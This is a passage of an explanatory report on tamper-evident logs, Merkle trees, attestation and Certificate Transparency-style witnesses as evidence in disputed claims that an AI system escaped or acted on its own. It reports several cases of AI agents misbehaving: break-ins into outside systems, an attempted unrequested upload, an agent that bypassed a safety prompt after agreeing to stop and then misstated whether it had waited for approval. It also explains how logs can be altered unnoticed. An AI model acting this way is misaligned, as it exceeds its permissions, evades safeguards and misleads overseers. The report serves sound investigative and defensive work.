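# Tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation as evidence about claimed AI incidents

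## What a disputed AI incident claims, and which records bear on it

Tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation are two sources of evidence about what a computer system did. A tamper-evident log is a record that lets a checker detect later changes or deletions, though it does not prevent them. In remote attestation, the form of hardware attestation that matters here, hardware signs a statement about which software it loaded, and someone at a distance checks it. Engineers developed both for ordinary computer security, but they are also relevant to the newer problem of how people outside an AI company can judge a claim that one of its systems has escaped or acted on its own.

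Suppose officials announce that an AI model has copied itself out of the company that built it and is running elsewhere. They ask for emergency control of the company's data centres. The company denies that anything left its systems. Legislators, judges and other governments must decide within days whom to believe, and none of them can inspect those systems themselves.

A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. The announcement's phrase "copied itself out" therefore means that a copy of the files containing the weights ended up somewhere new. Unauthorised copying of weights out of the systems meant to hold them is called exfiltration. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. A transcript is the stored record of an agent's reasoning, its commands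 and the outputs it received.

### The parts of the claim

News of such events tends to arrive in one piece. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) described an AI that "breaks free of human control and acts on its own". The officials in the hypothetical case are likewise making six assertions at once:

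- an event happened, meaning that some system did something outside its approved task;
- it happened at a certain time;
- a particular model did it;
- that model's weights left the company;
- no person instructed it;
- it is still going on.

Most of these claims can be true while others are false. An agent can break into a stranger's server over the internet while its weights stay where they were. An employee or a foreign intelligence service can also copy the weights out without the model's involvement. For a request for emergency powers, the most important question is probably whether the event is still going on, since an ongoing event may require switching machines off, while a finished one calls for an inquiry.

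The question of which model was involved can mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model (the trained weights), the agent (a particular configuration of instructions and tools around the model), the instance running on a particular machine, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. Thousands of instances can run the same configuration at once, and different agents can use the same weights. A company could therefore truthfully say that its agent did nothing, even if a customer's agent built on the same weights did what the officials describe.

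According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has a longer list of questions for investigators: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people, and whether several instances colluded. It also wants them to trace the behaviour back to training. METR concedes that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first investigations to establish the basic facts sooner. An emergency decision would have to rely on one of these narrower investigations.

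In a smaller dispute, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that a model from its Chinese competitor Alibaba had tried to send a file to a storage container in Beijing. Cohere published the report, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, on October 26, 2026. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead listed files, checked which transfer tools the machine had and tried to upload a test string. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox, a sealed test environment, had no outside connection. The task had not called for an upload, and a clean re-run of the same prompt produced a correct rule. Cohere put the frequency at fewer than one call in 100,000, which could still mean up to 100 a week in a service handling 10 million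 agent turns weekly. On Cohere's account, it is clear what happened, which model did it and that the upload failed. But Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was a leftover from training or a deliberate way to call home, which is what a government would most want to know.

### Degrees of "acted on its own"

The phrase covers very different conduct. If a person ordered the act, the phrase is wrong. In some cases nobody asked for the act, but a careless set-up permitted it because the operators had left access open and made no rule against using it. In others, the agent acted against its instructions or, in the most extreme cases, concealed what it did. One event can fit more than one of these descriptions, since careless set-ups often make disobedience possible.

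Researchers have proposed similar scales. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, describes a range from an agent that writes insecure code which a human then approves to an agent whose user has authorised it to act continuously without supervision. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the files that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves on a computer. They classify each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The indeterminate category is worth keeping because many real findings will belong there, and without it an investigator will feel pressure to choose one of the other three.

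Technical records can only partly distinguish these degrees. An order leaves a trace if it came through a channel that the system records, so investigators look for a person's message before the command. Finding no such message is much weaker evidence that nobody gave an order, because someone may have given it through another account or removed it from the transcript afterwards. Gruber and Hilgert point out that when an OpenClaw agent hands work to a helper agent, the helper's transcript can label the agent's instructions as coming from a user, which a hasty reader would mistake for a person's order.

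Careless set-ups are easier to document, because investigators can read the configurations and prompts. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told in all four prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

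Evidence that an agent acted against instructions usually lies in the order of logged events. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reconstructs a case in which an agent installed 107 unauthorised software components, and matches each of its claims to the log that supports it. A message thread contains another agent's decision to stand down on the installation, the first agent's acknowledgement, and then the contrary action. The shell log, which lists commands, shows that the installation stopped at a safety prompt and that the same command then ran again with an option that answers "yes" automatically. In the conversation log, the agent wrote "with your approval, I will proceed" in the same turn in which it ran the first command, which shows that it did not wait for approval, whatever its reasons.

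Detecting concealment usually requires comparing two records. Gruber and Hilgert treat a command that appears in the runtime log but is missing from the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. Investigators cannot tell from the gap alone who caused it.

None of these records shows intent directly. The closest evidence is the agent's written reasoning, which is unreliable. Just before the attempted upload to Beijing, the Alibaba model's reasoning included a statement that it would use no tools. Some AI providers now encrypt the reasoning and release only summaries, and Gruber and Hilgert cite studies in which models' reasoning often omitted the cues that had shaped their answers. The same inputs can also produce different actions on different runs, so even a complete record of the inputs does not give a unique explanation of the actions.

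An AI's conduct is no more reliable a guide to its intent. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to investigate alarming behaviour, starts from the point that confusion can produce the same act as malign intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a companion essay, adds that researchers investigating such behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) was Anthropic's first account of three of the four break-ins. In it, Anthropic judged them closer to operational failures because Claude's reasoning regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. In a later assessment of the three, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned with a bias towards continuing, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude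 said it believed. Part of the new evidence came from experiments in which researchers restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the transcript and changed the evidence in front of it. Stronger signs that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. An outsider with the transcript cannot repeat these experiments without being able to run the model.

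### Two errors

Good records should guard against both believing a false or inflated claim and accepting the denial of a true one. In the hypothetical case, both sides have a motive to mislead, since the officials would gain powers if the claim were believed and the company would avoid a takeover if its denial were accepted.

A claim about an AI incident can be exaggerated even when the incident happened. *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes two British academics on the summer's disclosures. Andrew Soltan of Oxford objected that this was not AI "going rogue on its own", because the testers had deliberately turned safeguards off. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London said that a warning about a model's hacking skill also advertises it. Xinhua has its own reasons to print such remarks about American companies. Neither academic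 denied that the break-ins had happened. They disputed how autonomously the AI had acted and the motive for publicity.

A company can deny an incident in good faith and be wrong. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a further set of transcripts, including one from January 2026 that contained the fourth break-in. Anthropic found that set only in August, while assembling material for METR, so it might have sincerely denied the January break-in if someone had accused it early that month. After finding the set, it screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

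### Hash, signature and commitment

Later checks on records rest on three basic tools. The first is the hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and no one can feasibly find two inputs with the same one. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" is 64 characters long and begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. A file of model weights many gigabytes long also yields 64 characters, so two parties can check that they hold the same model without sending it to each other. But if someone alters a single number in a stolen copy, its hash will no longer match the original's.

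A digital signature is a value made with a secret key that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows that the holder of the secret key approved a piece of data, but not that the data are true. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, observes that the software that runs an agent often also signs the agent's records, so that "the witness is also the suspect". If an operator secretly swapped in a different model, the records could still carry valid signatures. Sokolov compares such records to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes itself, in contrast to a flight recorder that an outside manufacturer has sealed.

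A commitment is a published hash that fixes what a record contained at a given time without revealing the contents. Suppose the company publishes the hash of its activity log on Monday and officials make their accusation on Friday. Investigators can obtain the log, recompute its hash and compare it with the published one. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the log since Monday. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not what changed or who changed it. For very short records, the company must mix in a secret random number before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could hash every likely entry and see which one matches.

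*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes an invented example in a security team, in which one agent finds a fault, another recommends a repair, a human approves it and a third agent carries it out. Commitments made at each step would later let an auditor test whether anyone had edited the transcript and whether the approval came before the action. The commitments protect only what the system had captured and committed to before the tampering, and an entry that was false when it was recorded would still match its hash.

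### Which records bear on which part

Five kinds of record may be relevant. The activity log is the system's own list of commands and events, including transcripts. Attestation is evidence of what software a machine loaded. An outgoing-traffic record lists what crossed the company's network boundary. Chip location is evidence of where particular AI chips are. The other party's logs belong to whoever was affected, such as a company that was broken into or a cloud provider whose machines supposedly host the copy. The entries below list what each record could bear on if it exists and is genuine.

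| Part of the claim | Activity log | Attestation | Outgoing-traffic record | Chip location | Other party's own logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event happened | Commands and their outputs | – | Unusual connections | – | Logins, uploads, changed files |
| When | Time of each entry | Time of each signed statement | Time of each transfer | Time of each location check | Times from a separate clock |
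| Which model | Model named in the entries | Software loaded, and weights if measured | – | – | Account or key used |
| Weights left | Access to the weight files | Software on the machines holding the weights | Volume and destination | Place of chips said to run a copy | Arrival of large files |
| A person instructed it | Prompts, approvals, settings | – | – | – | Messages or account records |
| It continues | New entries | Fresh statements | Open connections | Current place of the chips | New activity |

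The company or its suppliers will usually hold most of the first four kinds of record, and a government could seize or classify them. The last column matters because no single party sees the whole event. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes what each party can see when an operator builds an agent on another company's model. The model's vendor sees the calls to its model but not what the agent does outside them. An investigating authority can observe the agent but not those calls or the account behind them.

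People with no access are in a worse position. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve traces by which outsiders might detect an AI system operating beyond human control. It rates unexpected outside connections or replication across infrastructure as highly valuable evidence, but rates the feasibility of detecting such activity as low, rising to high for someone with regulatory access. The ratings draw on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and as of June 2026 its authors knew of no confirmed case to test them against.

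## How a log is built so that changes show

Most records of a disputed incident begin as entries in a log that the AI company keeps on its own machines. An ordinary log is a file that anyone with administrator access can edit. A tamper-evident log links its entries mathematically, so that a later change creates a mismatch that others can find.

### The hash chain

The simplest design is the hash chain. Each entry gets a hash that covers both the entry's own text and the hash before it:

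```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)
```

H is the hash function, the sign || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. A log of four entries about an agent could look like this:

```
h_1 = H(h_0 || "09:00 agent starts task")
h_2 = H(h_1 || "09:02 agent reads weight file")
h_3 = H(h_2 || "09:03 agent opens outside connection")
h_4 = H(h_3 || "09:05 agent ends task")
```

If an employee later changes the second entry to "agent reads user manual", a checker who recomputes the chain gets a value for h_2 that doesn't match the stored one. The employee can replace the stored h_2, but the stored h_3 was computed from the old h_2, so the mismatch moves to the third entry. Repairing h_3 moves it to the fourth. Deleting an entry or swapping two breaks the chain in the same way.

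The employee can repair h_4 too. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who holds the whole log can recompute every hash from the edited entry onward and produce a consistent chain. The edit shows only if someone outside the company has kept the old h_4, which commits to all four entries and so differs from the last hash of the rebuilt chain. A chain that has never left the company therefore proves little, whether the company or its accuser relies on it.

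Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions. With a hash chain alone, their checker found nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the change to the last entry, because no later entry exists to show a mismatch. It found no split views, in which an operator shows different histories to different people, because each history is a valid chain by itself. Nine out of ten overstates the protection a hash chain gives, because the simulated tamperer did not recompute the later hashes, and one who did would have escaped detection every time.

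### Keys that change with every entry

It is easier to protect a log from an intruder than from its own operator. In the late 1990s Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a scheme for a computer that an attacker may take over at some unknown moment. The computer shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each new entry it then does the following:

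1. It encrypts the entry and adds it to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute a message authentication code over the newest hash in the chain. This is a short tag that only a holder of the key can make or check.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one and permanently erases the old one.

A hash cannot feasibly be reversed, so an attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot work out the earlier keys. Without them, the attacker cannot make valid tags for altered versions of entry 500 or anything before it. The trusted machine knows the starting key, so it can derive all the later ones and check the whole log. In a dispute about an AI system, the attacker might be the AI agent itself, and even if it took over the logging computer, it could not secretly rewrite entries made before the break-in.

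The scheme cannot protect entries made after a break-in, because the attacker then controls what goes into the log. Schneier and Kelsey accept that no security measure can protect those entries. The attacker can also delete old entries, and the trusted machine will detect this only at its next contact with the logging machine. Preventing deletion requires a medium that cannot be erased, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. The design ends each log with a closing entry and then destroys the last key, so that nobody can shorten a finished log and close it again at an earlier point. An owner with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to the trusted machine could skip the scheme and send each entry there as it arises.

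In a message that Travis H. (2006) quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey added that such logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes an entry. A company that wanted to deceive would not meet that condition. It could keep the old keys instead of erasing them, and rewrite any entry that the trusted machine had not yet collected.

### Merkle trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that nobody can trust the log's operator. The operator must keep proving to outside auditors that the log is intact, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. A hash chain makes such proofs inefficient because an auditor has to go through the links one by one. In a log of 80 million events, proving that one event is present might take 800 MB of data, while Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about 3 KB.

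The saving comes from a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top value, the root, commits to every entry below it. For eight entries, e1 to e8, it looks like this:

```
                         root
                 /                  \
            n1234                    n5678
           /     \                  /     \
        n12       n34            n56       n78
       /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
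      n1   n2   n3   n4        n5   n6   n7   n8
      |    |    |    |         |    |    |    |
      e1   e2   e3   e4        e5   e6   e7   e8
```

Each value in the row above the entries is the hash of one entry. Every value higher up is the hash of the two below it, so n12 = H(n1 || n2). The operator periodically issues a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's current size and root.

An inclusion proof is a short list of hashes showing that an entry is in the log. Suppose an investigator has received e3 and holds the root from Monday's checkpoint. The operator supplies three hashes, n4, n12 and n5678, and the investigator computes:

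```
n3    = H(e3)
n34   = H(n3 || n4)
n1234 = H(n12 || n34)
root  = H(n1234 || n5678)
```

If the result equals Monday's root, the log contained e3 in exactly this form on Monday. The investigator does not need to see any of the other seven entries.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log for agents on personal computers with a proof size of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. In a log of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic screened, a proof would take 29 hashes.

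A consistency proof shows that a newer log only adds to an older one. Suppose an auditor kept the root, n1234, from when the log had four entries. The operator now presents a new root for eight entries, along with one hash, n5678. The auditor computes H(n1234 || n5678), and if the result equals the new root, the first four entries have not changed. If the operator had altered e2, the new tree would contain a different value in place of n1234, and the operator could not feasibly find a hash that combines with the old root to give the new one. The proof takes more hashes when the old root does not appear as a value in the new tree, as in Crosby and Wallach's example of a log that grows from three entries to seven.

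The log exposes changes only if someone asks for the proofs. An operator who knows that nobody will ever check a certain entry can change it without risk. Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting checkpoint on to auditors immediately. Auditors also have to compare the checkpoints they receive, or the operator could show them different versions of the log, known as a split view. Independent witnesses address this problem.

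### What the hashes leave open

Hashes protect an entry only after it has entered the log. If the logging software writes "agent reads user manual" while the agent is reading the weights, the false entry will still get a valid inclusion proof. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agent runs, acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. Recording and signing entries inside attested hardware would make false records harder to produce but would not rule them out.

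If an event never reaches the log, there is nothing to check. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder does not attempt completeness, because an agent that bypasses the recording software leaves no entry. In tests, NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and every expected call through its standard tool interface. Across ten scenarios, however, it captured only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that each scenario should have produced, because it does not yet cover some categories of event. If a company cites a log that shows no large file transfer, investigators first need to know whether every transfer had to pass through the point of capture, where an event is first recorded.

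Sequence numbers help reveal entries that disappear after capture. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that numbers its entries without gaps and, on restarting, rejects a log with a missing number. If it fails to write an entry, it stops instead of skipping a number. This numbering can't reveal an event that never received a number, because such an event leaves no gap.

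Entries can also be lost if the system fails after an action but before its record is stored, for example in a power failure. Waiting until each record is safely on disk before answering a request prevents this, and Beshane measured how much this wait slows a system on a single Apple computer. Without the wait, the system handled about 27,000 requests a second with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. Waiting reduced that to about 242 a second and raised the delay to 16 milliseconds. A company with heavy traffic will be tempted to use the faster setting, which puts the entries just before a crash most at risk, and an investigator may want to see those most.

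Cutting off the end of a log leaves a shorter log that passes every internal check. A closing entry helps only once the log is finished, so a running system usually writes a heartbeat, an entry made at fixed intervals whether or not anything has happened. If the heartbeats stop at 14:05 and other evidence shows that the machine ran until 15:00, then either logging failed or someone removed the later entries. Zhang's system similarly logs an entry at each tick of its internal resource accounting. However, an operator can invent heartbeats later. Zhang acknowledges that a user with full control of the computer can stop the recorder, edit the stored entries and rebuild the entire tree.

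The times in a log come from the machine's own clock, which may be wrong and which an agent with enough access could reset. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed common format for agent logs, forbids times that run backwards within a session and suggests comparing them with the times that outside servers recorded.

The company can get firmer evidence by sending its latest root to an outside timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. This proves that the entries existed by then, but not that the events happened when the entries say they did. It also limits how long an operator has to rewrite the log unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that if an agent takes one action a second, the operator has 100 seconds when the system publishes a root every 100 actions, and about 17 minutes when it publishes one every 1,000. An operator could also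 delay publication, so somebody has to check that the roots arrive on time.

### Designs for AI agents

The designs published in 2026 for AI agents contain little new cryptography. They adapt these older methods to what an agent does, and differ mainly in what they record and who can check it.

The Agent Flight Recorder stores eight things about each action, including what the model proposed, which safety rules the system checked, whether a human approved and what changed as a result. It chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them and places a hash that commits to the batch on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Two organisations in a dispute therefore don't need to have agreed beforehand on whose server to trust. Recording each action took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes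 for plain logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues project a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

Those measurements come mostly from simulated agents, but even a much larger overhead would hardly matter for an agent whose commands take seconds. The recorder also deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because AI providers may forbid customers to log it. This is a more serious drawback for disputes about autonomy. The log's structure makes searching easier. In one simulated incident, a keyword search of plain logs for the relevant safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one.

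NovaFabric packs a whole agent run into one file and seals it with a signature, an outside timestamp and an entry in a Merkle tree. It adds a signed statement that the software has removed secrets such as passwords, which could make a company more willing to hand the file over. In tests, it removed all 14 types of planted credential and left nine harmless decoys alone. When 314 machines sent it records at once, it lost none, but it handled only about 62 requests a second, and the slowest 1% took at least 26.8 seconds. No independent party has yet tried to verify one of its files.

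Beshane's prototype gives whoever makes a request a signed receipt showing whether the record had been written to disk. A customer who keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching entry, so part of the evidence is held outside the company from the start. Beshane replaced an earlier version of the system after its published performance figures were found not to match what the released software could do, which is a reason to treat the other prototypes' figures with some caution too.

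Sharif submitted the Agent Audit Trail format to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, in March 2026. It was an individual draft, not a standard, and was set to expire on September 29, 2026. The draft specifies a hash chain with optional signatures and requires an agent that resumes after a crash to add an entry recording the gap. It gives no measurements of overhead. To protect privacy, the logs contain only hashes of an agent's inputs, outputs and reasoning, so investigators would still need the originals from the company. If the law requires a company to erase an entry, the company replaces it with a marker containing the reason and the old entry's hash. An investigator can then see that something is missing but must rely on the company's explanation of why.

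Few companies seem to use tamper-evident logs. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven commercial and open-source tools for tracing agents in June 2026 and found none that offered cryptographic tamper evidence. Among the large cloud providers, the closest was an Amazon service that signs summaries of its log of customers' commands, but the summaries do not cover the content of an agent's prompts and replies. Seyedkazemi Ardebili designed a competing system and so has an interest in finding such a gap, and public documentation does not show what AI companies run internally. Even so, investigators today should probably expect ordinary logs that an administrator could have edited.

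### When a signature scheme weakens

Courts and inquiries may need evidence about an incident for years, and the cryptography behind it can weaken in that time. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement does not name the algorithms. They say that they see no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also declined to name the algorithms but confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

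It is therefore unclear whether the weaknesses concern signatures, hashes or neither. Both companies urge a faster move to the post-quantum standards, which mainly replace older encryption and signature methods rather than hash functions. Signatures therefore seem more likely to be affected, though no one has confirmed this. Beshane's receipts and Sharif's format both rely on elliptic-curve signatures. In July, Willison (2026) quoted a comment that included elliptic curves among the older techniques being replaced by post-quantum ones.

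If someone learned to forge a company's signatures, the inclusion and consistency proofs in its log would still work, because they consist only of hashes. An outsider who had kept the root from March could still show in December that nobody had changed the entries it covered. But the signatures would no longer prove who had issued a checkpoint. A forger could issue a backdated checkpoint in the company's name, and the company could disown a genuine one by blaming a forger. Signed receipts and timestamps would have the same problem. Schneier and Kelsey's tags do not use signatures, but their scheme sends the starting key under public-key encryption. Anyone who had recorded that message and could later decrypt it could derive every key in the log.

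A broken hash function would do more damage because the proofs depend on it. Someone who could find two inputs with the same hash might prepare a harmless and an incriminating version of an entry, log one and later produce the other. Schneier and Kelsey suggested using SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers published the first such pair in 2017.

Custodians can keep old evidence usable by renewing its timestamps. While the old signature scheme is still sound, the custodian sends the checkpoint, its signature and its existing timestamp to a service that timestamps them together using a newer scheme. If the old scheme is later broken, the new timestamp proves that the old signature existed before anyone could forge it. Renewing after the break is useless, because a forged signature could then get a new timestamp as easily as a genuine one. If the weakness is in the hash function, the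 custodian must also hash the original entries again with a stronger one, because a new signature over the old hashes would still depend on the weak function.

The replacement algorithm may also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no production system was affected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats the ability to switch algorithms as the real measure of readiness. It would be sensible to renew timestamps on important evidence under two unrelated schemes at once.

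Custodians also need to know when they must renew by, and the December statement does not help them work that out. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses have always existed, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. A judge looking at a signed checkpoint from autumn 2026 could not establish when forging it became possible, if it ever did. The two companies and the US government know more, and they could be the opposing parties in a dispute over an escaped model. There is no public sign that any of them has forged a signature. If several outsiders had each stored the root at the time, the judge could date the log from their matching copies instead of the signature.

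## Independent witnesses and the example of Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that protects the connection between web browsers and websites. Outsiders have stored and compared the roots of these logs for more than a decade. Several of the logs have failed publicly, so there is also evidence of how people react when a log's history is inconsistent.

### Why Google built it

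When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate, a file that ties a domain name to a public key. The browser accepts the certificate if a company it trusts has signed it. Browsers trust several hundred of these issuers, known as certificate authorities, and any of them can sign a certificate for any domain.

In 2011 someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and obtained a certificate for google.com. According to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* (2014), attackers used it on August 28 to intercept the connections of users in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the break-in since at least July 19. It had issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates, and the exact number may never be known because its records were incomplete. The eventual withdrawal of trust in DigiNotar also disrupted Dutch government services that relied on it, and for a time people in the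 Netherlands could not buy or sell cars. DigiNotar went bankrupt on September 20. Everyone else had depended on its records and its willingness to disclose what it knew, much as outsiders would depend on an AI company after a suspected escape.

Laurie's team at Google responded with a public log of all certificates. An issuer could still make a fraudulent one, but the domain's owner would be able to see it.

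### One certificate, step by step

transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* describes the route that a single certificate takes:

1. The owner of example.com asks an issuer for a certificate and proves control of the domain.
2. The issuer prepares a draft, which contains a marker that makes browsers reject it, and sends the draft to several logs.
3. Each log immediately returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The technical name for the promise is a signed certificate timestamp.
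4. The issuer puts the promises into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it.
5. When someone visits the site, the browser checks that the certificate contains enough promises from logs it recognises. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
6. Each log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and signs a new checkpoint, which Certificate Transparency calls a signed tree head.
7. A monitor, a service that reads the logs, finds the entry and alerts the owner of example.com, who knows whether the request was genuine.

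In step 3, the logs give a promise instead of an inclusion proof because a proof would take too long. Laurie explains that a log runs on machines in several places, which would first have to agree on the order of entries. During an outage that could take hours or days, and issuers would not accept the delay. But a dishonest log operator can promise to add a certificate and then not add it. Google therefore also checks whether certificates found on the public web are in the logs, as Hardenize's *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy* describes.

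Issuers log their certificates without an inspector having to make them, because site owners have no use for a certificate that browsers reject (step 5). In Google Chrome, a certificate without enough promises fails validation, and since 2018 visitors have seen a full-page warning when this happens, according to Slashdot's *Starting Today, Google Chrome Will Show Warnings for Non-Logged SSL Certificates*. A thief who steals an issuer's key must therefore either log the forged certificate, where its target can find it, or leave it unlogged and trigger the warning.

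Step 7 is easier to neglect, but a log protects no one unless somebody acts on what it contains. In *Follow up from weekly meet*, Dahlberg uses the example of an unauthorised certificate for 1.1.1.1, an address belonging to the internet company Cloudflare, to argue that even a capable organisation can find it hard to set up a working monitor.

### Split views and gossip

All of this assumes that the browser and the monitor see the same log. A log operator helping an attacker could show the victim's browser a tree that contains a forged certificate for google.com and show Google's monitor a tree without it. Both trees would have valid signatures and proofs, so neither the browser nor the monitor would notice the difference until they compared checkpoints.

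Laurie originally proposed gossip, in which a browser and a website would exchange a few checkpoints they had received from logs whenever the browser connected. If no consistency proof could link two checkpoints from the same log, the log's signatures on them would be evidence against it. In 2014 Laurie's team was still running simulations to work out what the participants should exchange and when.

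Gossip fails if the victim cannot communicate with anyone else. Dahlberg illustrates this with the FBI's dispute with Apple over unlocking an iPhone used by a gunman in San Bernardino. A phone in a police laboratory cannot compare checkpoints with other phones, so it could receive special software that no monitor ever sees. An inspector who views an AI company's log in a closed room is in much the same position.

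### Witness cosigning

The second answer is to compare checkpoints before anyone relies on them. A witness is an independent party that signs a log's checkpoint only after checking that the log has added entries without changing or removing earlier ones. If the isolated phone required signatures from several witnesses, the log's operator could not easily show it a history that nobody else sees.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, sets out the exchange:

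1. The log sends the witness a new signed checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that this witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature against the public key it has on file.
3. It compares the stated old size with the size in its own memory. If they differ, it refuses and returns the correct size, so that an honest log that has lost track can try again.
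4. It checks the consistency proof. If the log has not grown, the old and new roots must be identical.
5. If every check succeeds, the witness saves the new checkpoint, signs it along with the current time and returns the signature.

In step 5, the witness saves the checkpoint before signing it because, if it signed first, two requests arriving together could make it lose its record of the larger checkpoint and accept a shorter history. When a proof fails, the witness may keep the request as evidence against the log.

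In the specification's example, a log grows from 20,852,014 entries to 20,852,163, and the witness never receives the 149 new entries. It needs to store only the latest checkpoint for each log, and a proof can contain at most 63 hashes, so one small server can serve many logs. The specification recommends that witnesses sign with ML-DSA-44, a post-quantum signature scheme that the weaknesses announced in December 2026 do not affect.

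Keeping only the latest checkpoint is a drawback for an incident inquiry. An investigator in December may need the March checkpoint, and the company may be the only party that kept it. Someone outside the company should archive every signed checkpoint.

### How many witnesses are enough

A single witness could collude with the log, so checkers usually require signatures from several. Suppose there are N witnesses and a checkpoint needs k signatures. To pass off two conflicting histories, the log must collect k signatures for each, or 2k in total. If no witness signed both, there could be at most N signatures. The remaining signatures must come from witnesses that signed twice:

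```
witnesses that must sign both histories >= 2k - N
```

An honest witness never signs both, because the second history fails its consistency check.

With seven witnesses and five required signatures, at least 2 × 5 − 7 = 3 witnesses must sign both of two conflicting histories. Two dishonest witnesses are not enough, because each history would still need three honest signatures, and the five honest witnesses will each sign only one history. With three dishonest witnesses, each history needs two more signatures, and the log can get them by showing one history to two of the four honest witnesses and the other history to the remaining two.

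A higher requirement makes fraud harder but also makes it easier for the log to stall, since fewer witnesses can be offline:

| Witnesses (N) | Signatures required (k) | Minimum that must sign both | Number that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

In the last row, the log could show two different histories to two separate groups of honest witnesses. Valsorda notes in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that a rule of three out of ten is still safe if monitors collect signatures from at least eight witnesses. Any group of three then shares at least one witness with the monitors' eight, because 3 + 8 − 10 = 1. The witness protocol does not yet specify how monitors should get the extra signatures.

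The formula also depends on the witnesses being independent of the log. Valsorda's keyserver, a service for looking up people's public encryption keys, requires signatures from two of three witnesses. These belong to Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation, which also runs the keyserver. By the formula, only one witness has to sign both histories, and Geomys could be that one. Nothing suggests that it would, and the service is partly a demonstration. But an AI company that counted its own witness would deserve less trust than the number of signatures implied.

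### What happened when logs failed

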